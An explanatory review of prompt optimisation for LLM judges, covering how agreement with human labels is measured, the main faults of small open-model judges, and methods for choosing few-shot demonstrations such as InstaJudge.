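# Prompt optimisation from a few labelled examples for LLM judges, and what it does for small models

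## What an LLM judge is and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model with a prompt that tells it to score, grade or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use LLM judges because people evaluate open-ended text well but are slow and expensive, while older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text and miss most of what makes an answer good. A judge's verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match those of the people it replaces. Prompt optimisation automatically searches for the judge prompt that gives the closest match, using outputs that people have already labelled and leaving the model itself unchanged.

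Much of the practical interest is in small models, meaning open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with roughly 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A team can run one on its own hardware, keep private data in house and rely on the model not changing. Small judges also cost less to run. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) report that 1,000 verdicts cost about 50 dollars with an established judge built on GPT-4 and 21 cents with their own judge, which has fewer than 10 billion parameters. The open question is whether a small judge, improved only through its prompt, can agree with people as well as a much larger one does.

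### From input to verdict

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole process in one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the item to judge, $C$ is the context around it (chiefly the prompt template), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that comes out. In practice a program first copies the item into the slots of a template. The model then generates text, and a parser, usually a few lines of code, searches that text for the verdict and turns it into a number or a label. A short template for grading summaries might look like this:

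```
You grade summaries of news articles for faithfulness.
3 = every claim is in the article; 2 = one minor claim is not;
1 = a major claim is not.
Graded example: {example article, example summary, score}
Article: {article}
Summary: {summary}
Finish with a line of the form "Score: N".
```

The last line lets a parser find the verdict. A model may write "Response 1 is better" or "The better one is response 1", as Gu and colleagues note, and a rule written for one phrasing will miss the other. Prescribing the final line helps, and so does showing the model a finished example. Constrained decoding is stricter. At each step of generation, it blocks every token that would break a required format such as JSON. This guarantees a readable verdict, but it can distort the model's output distribution and lower the quality of its writing. Some judges avoid parsing and use the probability that the model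 assigns to "Yes" as a score between 0 and 1. Broken output is one of several faults that lower small judges' agreement with people, since a verdict that the parser cannot read cannot be counted as matching a person's.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) sorts judges by the number of outputs they receive. A pointwise judge gets one output and returns a score or a pass/fail label. A pairwise judge gets two and picks the better one, often with a tie as a third option. Salinas and colleagues write the pairwise judge as a function with values from 0 (the first output is better) to 1 (the second is better).

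A judge's scores and its pairwise comparisons can disagree. According to *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge can give output A a 5 and output B a 4 and still not choose A when it sees both. Pairwise verdicts can also run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models and people agree more closely on comparisons than on scores. However, the verdict in a comparison can depend on which output comes first. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and average the results. This doubles the number of judge calls, and Salinas and colleagues found that it raised agreement with people.

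### What can change in a prompt

A judge prompt has four parts that an optimiser can alter:

- the instructions, which state the task and the steps to follow;
- the rubric, which gives the criteria and the meaning of each score;
- the demonstrations, which are labelled examples for the model to imitate;
- the output format.

The division is a convention. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), for instance, divides prompts into role, context, tasks and output format. More importantly, optimisers differ in which parts they change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tried five optimisers on a judge of online-shopping chatbots. One had a stronger model write twelve candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one, and changed only the rubric. Two others changed only the choice of demonstrations. Salinas and colleagues crossed 80 prompts with seven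 open models and several other settings, giving 4,480 judges, and found that the output format, meaning the form in which the judge stated its preference, mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects items with their verdicts, puts them into a template and trains the model to reproduce the verdicts. Gu and colleagues mention one such judge whose developers trained it on 20,000 pairwise comparisons. Prompt optimisation instead produces a text, which a person can read, correct by hand or try on a different model. It also works with models available only through a vendor's interface. However, a prompt can supply only as much new information as fits inside it, and for everything else the judge depends on what the model can already do.

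### The optimisation problem

Write $J(x; p)$ for the verdict that a fixed model returns on item $x$ under prompt $p$, and $y_i$ for the human label on item $i$. With $n$ labelled examples, the task is to find

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A\big(J(x_i; p),\, y_i\big)$$

where $A$ is a function that rewards agreement. *The Prompt Report* (2024) gives the same objective for prompt templates in general. For pass/fail labels, $A$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, used scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and gave half credit for a miss by one step, which amounts to $A = 1 - |J - y|$.

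Prompt optimisers search over text, so they have no gradient to follow. They propose candidate prompts, run the judge with each and keep those that score well. The method in *From Monolithic to Modular* keeps the old prompt unless the best new candidate beats it on separate validation examples. With any method, the winning prompt's score is biased upward on the examples used to select it, so a fair estimate needs a held-out set of labelled examples that played no part in the search.

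In practice $n$ is usually between 20 and 100. Kleinkop and colleagues started their first tuning pass after 20 labels, and in one set-up they tested candidates on at most 40 examples to limit the cost. Granqvist and colleagues tuned on 20 examples and checked on 10. Even that took five domain experts, who each scored 35 outputs on four criteria, for 700 judgements. Mean agreement on the ten check questions rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Over four criteria, that is a gain of 2.5 points out of 40, so agreement can be measured only coarsely with so few labels.

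### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human one. It is easy to interpret, but it is misleading when most items have the same label. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers and the judge passes all 100. Accuracy is 90%, yet the judge has missed all ten answers that people failed, and it may pass any answer it is given.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

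$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The chance agreement $p_e$ is what two raters would reach if each kept their own overall label rates but assigned labels independently. In the example, $p_e = 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so kappa is 0. A second judge passes 90 answers and agrees with people on 85 passes and 5 failures. Its accuracy is also 90%, but $p_e$ falls to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is about 0.44. A search that maximised accuracy would rank the two judges equally. Where scores have an order, a weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weights, under which a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

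The discrepancy is common in real data. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had LLMs mark trivia answers as correct or incorrect. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers, but its Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.59. They prefer pi because kappa takes each rater's own label rates as given, and so treats part of any difference in leniency as chance, whereas pi pools the two raters' rates. For the judge that passes everything, pi is about −0.05.

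Kappa can also understate agreement. If people give all 30 items the same label and the judge disagrees once, agreement is 97% and kappa is 0. Granqvist and colleagues met a version of this problem on two of their four criteria, where the annotators' majority vote contained no negative labels. They attribute the low kappa there largely to that imbalance and advise reading the exact match rate alongside it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, likewise treats the gap between raw agreement and kappa as informative.

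Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters and tolerates missing labels, which suits projects where each annotator sees only part of the data. Its formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure disagreement: match or mismatch for categories, squared distance for numbers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which compared judges of AI agents with three human annotators, reports a mean alpha of 0.73 on its development set and 0.67 on its test set.

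Rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order they produce. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank and, where there are no ties, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, Mistral 7B had a pi of only 66, but it put the nine models under test in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, level with GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that is too lenient towards everyone still ranks well. That makes rank correlation useful for leaderboards and a weak target for tuning. With 6,500 verdicts per judge, Salinas and colleagues could not separate a 32-billion-parameter judge from a 72-billion one by rank correlation (0.90 against 0.88, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07). Raw agreement did separate them, at 0.48 and 0.50 with a standard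 deviation of 0.006, and they optimised that instead.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human one, $\frac{1}{n}\sum|J(x_i;p) - y_i|$, in scale points, so lower is better. Kleinkop and colleagues use it because their target is the mean of three human scores from 1 to 5, which is often a fraction such as 3.67, so a whole-number verdict can rarely match it exactly. Constant offsets also increase mean absolute error but don't affect rank correlation. A judge that scores every item exactly one point too high has a rank correlation of 1, a mean absolute error of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

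These figures should be compared with how often people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed among themselves 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), so by that standard the judge had little room to improve. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. Claims that a judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other need more care. Granqvist and colleagues got such a result, but noted that they had compared the judge with a majority vote, which smooths out individual quirks, whereas a comparison of two annotators includes the quirks of both.

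### The share of the gap closed

Let $S$ be the agreement score of a small judge and $L$ that of a large one, on the same held-out labels and by the same measure. One way to express how far tuning brings the small judge towards the large one is

$$G_1 = \frac{S_{tuned} - S_{untuned}}{L_{untuned} - S_{untuned}}$$

This is the relevant figure for a team that runs a large judge with an ordinary prompt and wonders whether a tuned small one could replace it. It leaves open what the same effort would have done for the large judge. If both judges get tuned, the share becomes

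$$G_2 = 1 - \frac{L_{tuned} - S_{tuned}}{L_{untuned} - S_{untuned}}$$

which measures how much of the large judge's original lead has gone once both have a good prompt. Some invented scores show how far apart the two can be:

| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Large judge | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The small judge gains 0.15 against an original gap of 0.20, so $G_1$ is 75%. After tuning, the large judge still leads by 0.15, so $G_2$ is only 25%. The difference between the two versions is always the large judge's gain divided by the original gap. If the large judge had gained nothing, both versions would give 75%. If it had gained 0.15, $G_2$ would be zero, and with any larger gain $G_2$ would be negative, because tuning would have widened the gap. Tuning could narrow or widen the gap, because a large judge may have less room to improve or may make better use of a detailed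 rubric.

Both ratios become unstable when the original gap is small. If the judges start at 0.60 and 0.62, a gain of 0.01 counts as half the gap. If the large judge starts no higher than the small one, the ratios have no useful meaning. A share computed from accuracy is also not comparable with one computed from kappa. Both formulas work unchanged for mean absolute error, where lower is better, because the signs cancel.

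Published studies often report a judge's improvement over its own untuned version instead. Kleinkop and colleagues, for example, give the percentage by which tuning reduces a judge's error. A 30% reduction could close all or hardly any of the gap to a larger judge, depending on the larger judge's error. Computing $G_1$ requires at least one score from an untuned large judge on the same labels, and computing $G_2$ also requires tuning the large judge.

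## Where small models fall short as judges

A low agreement score does not show what is wrong with a judge. One small judge may reach sensible verdicts but write them in a form the parser cannot read. Another with the same kappa may write valid JSON but be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A better prompt could fix the first judge but would do little for the second. It therefore helps to separate five faults, each with its own test, though a judge can have several at once.

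| Fault | Test | Can a prompt repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | Count the verdicts that the parser fails to read | Usually |
| Misuse of the scale | Compare how often the judge and people use each score | Largely |
| Ignorance of the local scoring policy | Sort the disagreements by type, state the missing rule and run the judge again | Yes, if the labels reveal the rule |
| Random variation | Repeat the verdict, or reorder the input | Only a little |
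| Inability to tell whether the answer is right | Show the judge the correct answer and measure the gain | Only where the model has an ability that it is not using |

### Unparseable output

In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of model responses in seven languages. Each reply had to contain five verdicts, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The parser recovered only 63% of the verdicts from Phi-4-mini, 73% from Qwen2.5-7B and 74% from Llama-3.1-8B, against 95% from Qwen3-32B and almost all from GPT-5. The demanding format probably explains much of the loss. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), where Llama-3.1-8B was asked for a single word, it gave a readable verdict 99.98% of the time.

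Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found the same dependence on difficulty. On 15 harmless test items, most models above 1.5 billion parameters could include a JSON object in their reply, but few could return only JSON. On long items about jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning cut the share of well-formed replies to between 74% and 85% for many models of up to 32 billion parameters. Some judges answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". Dropbox also got malformed output when it moved a judge to a smaller model.

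Changing the prompt can recover part of the loss. Mikhailov and colleagues also tried asking for a short rationale before each verdict. For the three judges with the most unreadable output, the share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 points and macro-F1 by 7.0 points. (Macro-F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.) Six of the other nine judges got worse, so the change helped mainly where there was a format problem.

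Making every verdict readable would not close the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B. Of the verdicts that the parser could read, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people on about 43% and Qwen3-32B on about 63%. These percentages assume that the accuracy figures count unreadable verdicts as errors, as macro-F1 does here.

### Misuse of the scale

A judge can understand every item and still use some labels too often and others too rarely. In *PRIMEAPE*, people called 95% of the safety comparisons ties. Most judges, including large ones, chose ties far less often than people did. Llama-3.1-8B had a macro-F1 of 8 on safety, while a program that always answered "tie" would have scored 39. You can detect this fault by counting the labels, before reading any items.

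Leniency is a common failing of small judges. Thakur and colleagues modelled a judge that gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability $P_+$, so it accepts a share $(1-P_c)P_+$ of wrong answers. They estimated $P_c$ at 0.70 and $P_+$ at 0.87 for Mistral 7B, which would therefore accept about 26% of wrong answers. For GPT-4 Turbo the estimates were 0.87 and 0.69, which gives 9%. Large models can be lenient too. Llama-3 70B had a $P_+$ of 0.90, but its $P_c$ was higher than Mistral 7B's.

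With numeric scores, a judge may also use only one or two values for nearly everything or use the scale upside down, as some small judges did when rating chatbots. One check for this is to redefine 1 as the best score and see whether the judge reverses its scores. Researchers still treat scale direction as an open problem for newer models. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), for example, audits seven judges for such a bias, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B.

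Wording can move a small judge's threshold. When Laddha and colleagues added a "Lenient" persona to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. A "Strict" persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points when it reasoned at length. These personas were meant to mislead the judges, but an optimiser can use the same sensitivity to correct a judge that starts out too lenient or too strict. Qwen3-14B hardly moved under any persona when it gave one-word verdicts, which makes it harder to manipulate and perhaps harder to correct. Thakur and colleagues also found their better judges difficult to steer.

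### Ignorance of the local scoring policy

Many scoring rules are conventions that no model could guess. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) count a number as correct if it is within 1% of the true value for a simple lookup, 5% for a median and 25% for a trend. Even a judge that knew the subject perfectly would disagree with these labels until someone told it the tolerances.

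Grading trivia also depends on conventions, such as whether to accept "Edward" for "Edward VI" in a list of Tudor monarchs. The annotators in the study by Thakur and colleagues marked such incomplete answers wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked 34% of them wrong and Llama-3 70B 23%, although both rejected more than 96% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing. These were among the best judges in the study, so they probably applied a different standard to partial answers. Biskupski and Kleber saw something similar when they read the explanations of GPT-4o and QwQ 32B. The few poor explanations came from interpreting the task differently from the annotator.

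If a much stronger model makes the same mistakes as the small one with the same prompt, the prompt probably lacks a rule. Prompt optimisation is well suited to fixing this, because the labels reflect the policy even when nobody has written it down. They also reflect the annotator's quirks, and an optimiser can't separate these from the policy if one person supplied all the labels.

### Random variation

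Running a judge twice on identical input with its randomness turned down is a weak test, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Biskupski and Kleber ran twelve models five times over all their items with randomness turned down. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%, and Gemma2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that stable scores do not establish that an open judge agrees with people.

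A better test changes something that should not matter, such as the order of the two responses. In *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen2.5-7B picked the same response in both orders only 31% of the time, compared with 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for GPT-5. Much of this inconsistency was bias, as Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response in both orders in 46% of comparisons. Qwen3-32B had no overall preference for either position but still changed its verdict 32% of the time, which looks more like noise on close calls. Averaging repeated runs reduces such noise, but cancelling a preference for the first position requires swapping the order.

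Noise seems to affect small judges most. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) focuses on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters because variance limits them most, whereas larger models come close to the maximum score on its data. A prompt with sharper criteria may reduce the number of close calls, but it cannot stop a judge from changing its verdict on those that remain.

### Inability to tell whether the answer is right

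Han and colleagues tested this fault directly by giving judges the same answers with and without a key. Their 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, and a program computed every correct answer from a database of 45,441 devices. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The judges saw each answer under three conditions: with the key and the tolerance rule, with passages from the scientific literature, or with nothing but the question. Cohen's kappa against the computed verdicts was as follows:

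| Judge | With the key | With passages | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |

Without the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The weakest of the six systems answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time, yet Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both ranked it first. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%.

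These questions are an extreme case. A judge cannot check the median of hundreds of measurements by reading a few passages, and even Claude Opus 5.5's kappa fell by almost half without the answer key. Part of the drop may reflect the missing tolerance rule, which the judges received only with the key. Even with the key, both small judges trailed the large one by 0.3 or more, on a task that mostly requires comparing an answer with a known value. Qwen3-8B was too lenient, accepting 17% of wrong answers and rejecting 7% of right ones. Qwen3-14B accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 17% of right ones. A prompt might correct these errors, but it cannot supply the database. Where a reference answer exists, showing it to the judge is the direct remedy for that.

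Thakur and colleagues ran a simple test of whether a judge can use a reference answer. They submitted answers copied word for word from the reference, then dummy answers such as "Yes" and "Sure". Some judges rejected a number of the copied answers, and some, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted many of the dummy answers.

### SLMJury and judges that see the answer

Some of the highest scores for small judges come from tests in which the judge has the key. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two models answered questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning: a strong one with 32 billion parameters and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the 16 judges. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and had to say whether the model was right. A program supplied the true verdicts. Each judge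 made 64,824 judgements per configuration, either with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, or with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning first. A selection of the results, in per cent accuracy:

| Judge | One-word verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55 | 87.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51 | 87.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56 | 87.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45 | 86.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.15 | 65.53 |

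Qwen3-4B comes within two points of Phi-4, so beyond about 4 billion parameters the choice of model family matters more than size. But these figures measure how well a judge matches an answer to a key more than how well it judges independently. Laddha and colleagues call judging without a reference "a distinct, harder task". In the solar-cell results, Qwen3-8B agreed with the computed verdicts on 85% of answers when it had the key and 49% when it didn't.

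A judge that passed every answer would also do well on parts of this test. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, it would score about 89%, because the two answering models solved 95% and 82% of the problems.

The gain from reasoning depends on the subject. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges that could answer with or without reasoning did better with a one-word verdict. On WinoGrande, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71% to 95%. Reasoning added no knowledge, so the model already had an ability that it could not use when limited to one word. An optimiser that can change the output format could find this kind of improvement.

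The judges rank differently on open-ended scoring. Phi-4, the best at judging whether answers are correct, falls to ninth on 80 conversations from MT-Bench, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that always reasons before answering, comes first with 0.57. These correlations measure agreement with the scores of two much larger models, so they are little evidence of agreement with people. On SummEval, where people scored 1,600 summaries, Phi-4 again leads the 16 judges, but its correlation with the human scores is only 0.52, well below what its 89.55% accuracy on the other tasks might suggest.

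### Longer prompts and small judges

Giving small judges the rules and definitions they may lack often does not help. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general-purpose models with five types of prompt: a basic one, a variant that asks for the verdict first, one with detailed criteria, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asks the judge to review its own assessment. The test set had 534 items in eight categories, such as harmful advice, leaked personal information and factual errors. One person labelled all the items, so there is no measure of agreement between human labellers to compare the models with.

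The study first removed seven models that failed the format test. It then required an average F1 of at least 0.85 from models of up to 9 billion parameters, and more than 0.9 from larger ones. Even with the lower threshold, Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer that remained. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96 on the step-by-step prompt. Models of 32 billion parameters or more gained from the elaborate prompts. Most smaller ones did better with the basic prompt or the detailed criteria, and extra instructions or examples often didn't help them. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception and did best with step-by-step reasoning.

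Thakur and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024 when they lengthened the judge's instructions from 45 to 301 tokens, adding guidelines and then examples. Agreement with people rose slightly for their three best judges and fell for the others. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a newer model, also did worse with added criteria. Its score on RewardBench 2, a test of choosing the best of several responses, fell from 57.0 without a rubric to 50.6 with rubrics it wrote itself, and from 67.6 to 60.6 with its reasoning mode on.

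Optimisation could still help small models. Biskupski and Kleber selected models by their average over all five prompts, which penalises a model that works well with one prompt and badly with the rest. They did not search for the best wording for each small model. An optimiser that tests its candidates on labelled examples would discard a long rubric that lowers agreement, so it makes sense to include short prompts among the candidates. The study is also limited by the age of its models. It appeared in March 2026, but its models, such as Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, date from early 2025 or before.

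### JudgeBench and newer small models

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known evidence that judges cannot recognise correct answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. They kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, style gave judges little clue to which was right. Judges saw each of the 350 pairs in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

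GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% with the second prompt. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's result as little better than guessing. That is true if guessing means picking one answer at random and keeping it in both orders, which would score 50%. Guessing separately for each order would score only 25%.

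A model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the answer pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems. This supports the view that a prompt cannot make a model much better at judging answers than at solving the problems. The pairs were also unusually hard to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judging accuracy fell to 44.8% when it wrote the answers itself. Reasoning models soon did much better, with o3-mini reaching 80.9% on the original pairs.

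*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 73.1% on JudgeBench for an untuned Qwen3-8B. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 56.6%, because the same models score higher in the newer evaluation. GPT-4o scores 68.3% there, a gain of 12 points, and Llama-3.1-8B scores 61.7%, a gain of 21. The items may well be the same, since the newer percentages fit a total of 350 pairs. But each judge now had five votes per pair, and the scoring was probably more forgiving in other ways too. Scores on RewardBench 2 also vary with the set-up. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B scores 74.4% in the evaluation by Xie and colleagues, which used ten votes, and 67.6% in *Beyond Rubrics*.

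Comparisons within the newer evaluation are safer. Qwen3-8B beats the older Llama-3.1-8B by 11 points and GPT-4o by 5, though the pairs put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Qwen3-32B scores 75.7%, which is about one standard error above Qwen3-8B for 350 pairs. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, reaches 83.1%. Small size is therefore less of a problem in newer models, but large models of the same generation still score higher.

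Results from late 2026 are similarly divided. On the human preferences in *PRIMEAPE*, the untuned Qwen3-32B had a macro-F1 of 46.5, almost level with GPT-5 at 46.8, and was slightly ahead on overall quality. The three judges with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored between 21 and 26, but they are also older models, so their lower scores could be due to size, age or both. In the solar-cell study, where the judge had to know whether a technical answer was true, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B remained far behind a current large model.

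## Choosing the labelled examples that the judge sees

The most direct way to use a labelled example is to copy it into the prompt as a demonstration. Most of the prompts discussed here hold between three and sixteen examples, so the main decision is which ones to show.

### What demonstrations can teach

An example with a completed verdict shows the judge the output format. Two similar items with different scores show where the boundary between those scores lies, and the full set of scores suggests how strict the annotators are. Examples are therefore useful when a judge misuses the scale or hasn't been given the local policy, but they contain too few facts to make up for missing knowledge.

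Labelled examples have a well-documented effect on how strict a judge is. In *UDHRBench* (2026), four judges decided whether chatbot answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, first from written instructions alone and then with four demonstrations added, one clear and one borderline for each label. Fanar-C-2-27B, a judge with 27 billion parameters, was far too lenient with instructions alone and caught only 26% of the violations. With the demonstrations it caught 45%, but its precision (the share of answers it flagged that were real violations) fell from 87% to 79%. Its Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, rose from 0.34 to 0.51. GPT-4o-mini's kappa barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.77. The two judges' figures cover different sets of answers, because GPT-4o-mini judged all 3,356 while Fanar's safety filter blocked about a third of them.

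Fanar raised more alarms with lower precision, which suggests that the examples moved its threshold more than they improved its ability to spot violations. The threshold can also move in the wrong direction. Grok 4.1 Fast already had more missed violations than false alarms, and with the examples its misses rose from 229 to 258.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a similar shift in ten newer judges, including Qwen 3.8 27B. When the judges compared answers with a key, accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of their errors under a minimal prompt and 52% under a long prompt with examples, while accuracy hardly changed. Agreement with people on the toxicity of sentences rose from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941, but agreement on sentiment stayed at 0.96. The long prompt also had more detailed instructions, so the examples may explain only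 part of these changes.

### Random and stratified choice

The obvious baseline is to draw examples at random, but this often leaves out rare labels. If 10% of the items have a given label, a random set of eight has a 43% chance of containing none of them. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing from each label separately. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) spreads its demonstrations evenly over the human ratings, so eight demonstrations over four labels would give two for each label. The alternative is to keep the proportions of the labelled data, which also shows the judge how often annotators use each score.

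Researchers disagree about whether the examples should be easy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff picked sentences on which annotators largely agreed and whose scores lay near fixed points of the scale. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) also used cases on which annotators agreed, one per label, and found that in most cases they barely improved the judge's agreement with people. One exception was Claude 3 Sonnet, whose agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. A judge that starts at 4.5% is probably using the scale in a completely different way from the annotators. If a judge already applies the scale correctly, an uncontroversial example may add little new information.

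Whatever rule is used to choose the examples, an example in the prompt cannot also be used to test the judge. Wen and colleagues remove an example from the prompt whenever the judge has to grade that same item.

### InstaJudge: match the distribution, then keep the hardest set

Jang and Silavong (2025), in *INSTAJUDGE*, describe a method from J.P. Morgan that combines proportional sampling with a preference for difficult examples. They call it distribution-preserving few-shot sampling. It has four steps:

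1. Compute the share $P_i$ of each label $i$ in the labelled data.
2. For $N$ slots, draw $n_i = \max(\lfloor N P_i \rfloor, 1)$ random examples with label $i$.
3. Repeat the draw to get several candidate sets (ten in the experiments).
4. Have the judge grade the examples in every set, and keep the set on which it agrees least with the human labels.

With eight slots and label shares of 10, 10, 20 and 60%, the second step works out as follows:

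| Share of the labels | Share × 8 | Rounded down | Examples drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 4 | 4 |

This makes seven examples and leaves one slot empty. The printed pseudocode has "min" where the formula above has "max". With "min", it would draw only two examples here and none with either rare label. The text guarantees at least one example per label, so Jang and Silavong must have meant "max". Even with "max", the number of examples only roughly matches the number of slots. Five labels with shares of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 80% would produce ten examples for eight slots.

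The fourth step is based on the idea that a judge learns most from cases it gets wrong. It needs few judge calls, about 80 for ten sets of eight examples. However, it doesn't test whether the chosen set improves the judge's verdicts on other items. It also can't distinguish a judge's mistake from an annotator's, so it will tend to favour sets that contain wrong labels. J.P. Morgan had reviewers check the labels, and they agreed with 93% of the first labels and sent the rest back. A team with a single annotator would benefit from rechecking the winning examples before using them. Jang and Silavong also point out that if the initial prompt is poor, the judge fails on many sets and the choice among them becomes largely random.

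Preserving the distribution also preserves its skew, so if people pass 90% of the answers, the formula fills the eight slots with seven passes and one failure. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested such imbalances on a judge of video question answering. The judge's acceptance rate rose above the human rate when the examples were strongly skewed towards acceptance, but stayed close to the human consensus when they were balanced or skewed towards rejection. It therefore makes sense to try a balanced set as well when the data has many passes.

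### What InstaJudge gained

The library needs a small labelled set, usually 20 to 50 examples. Jang and Silavong tested it with GPT-4o as the judge on four in-house datasets of 100 to 1,250 items. The judge rated answers from question-answering systems and topics that a tool had assigned to customers' messages, using eleven criteria in all. They ran the comparison with five-fold cross-validation and two existing optimisation toolkits, DSPy and AdalFlow. The last column of the table below is a plain mean over the eleven criteria and both toolkits. It is only a rough guide because it mixes F1 scores for categories with correlations for numeric scores.

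| Change to the prompt | Average relative gain | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | – | 0.36 |
| Instructions rewritten | 27% | 0.41 |
| Instructions rewritten, demonstrations chosen by the toolkit | 36% | 0.44 |
| Distribution-preserving demonstrations | 56% | 0.47 |
| Distribution-preserving demonstrations, instructions rewritten | 64% | 0.49 |

Examples alone did better than rewritten instructions alone, and combining the two helped only slightly more. Some of the percentage gains look large because the baseline scores were close to zero. In one case the correlation rose from 0.045 to 0.272, a gain of about 500%, which raises the average considerably. The median gain from the examples was 28%.

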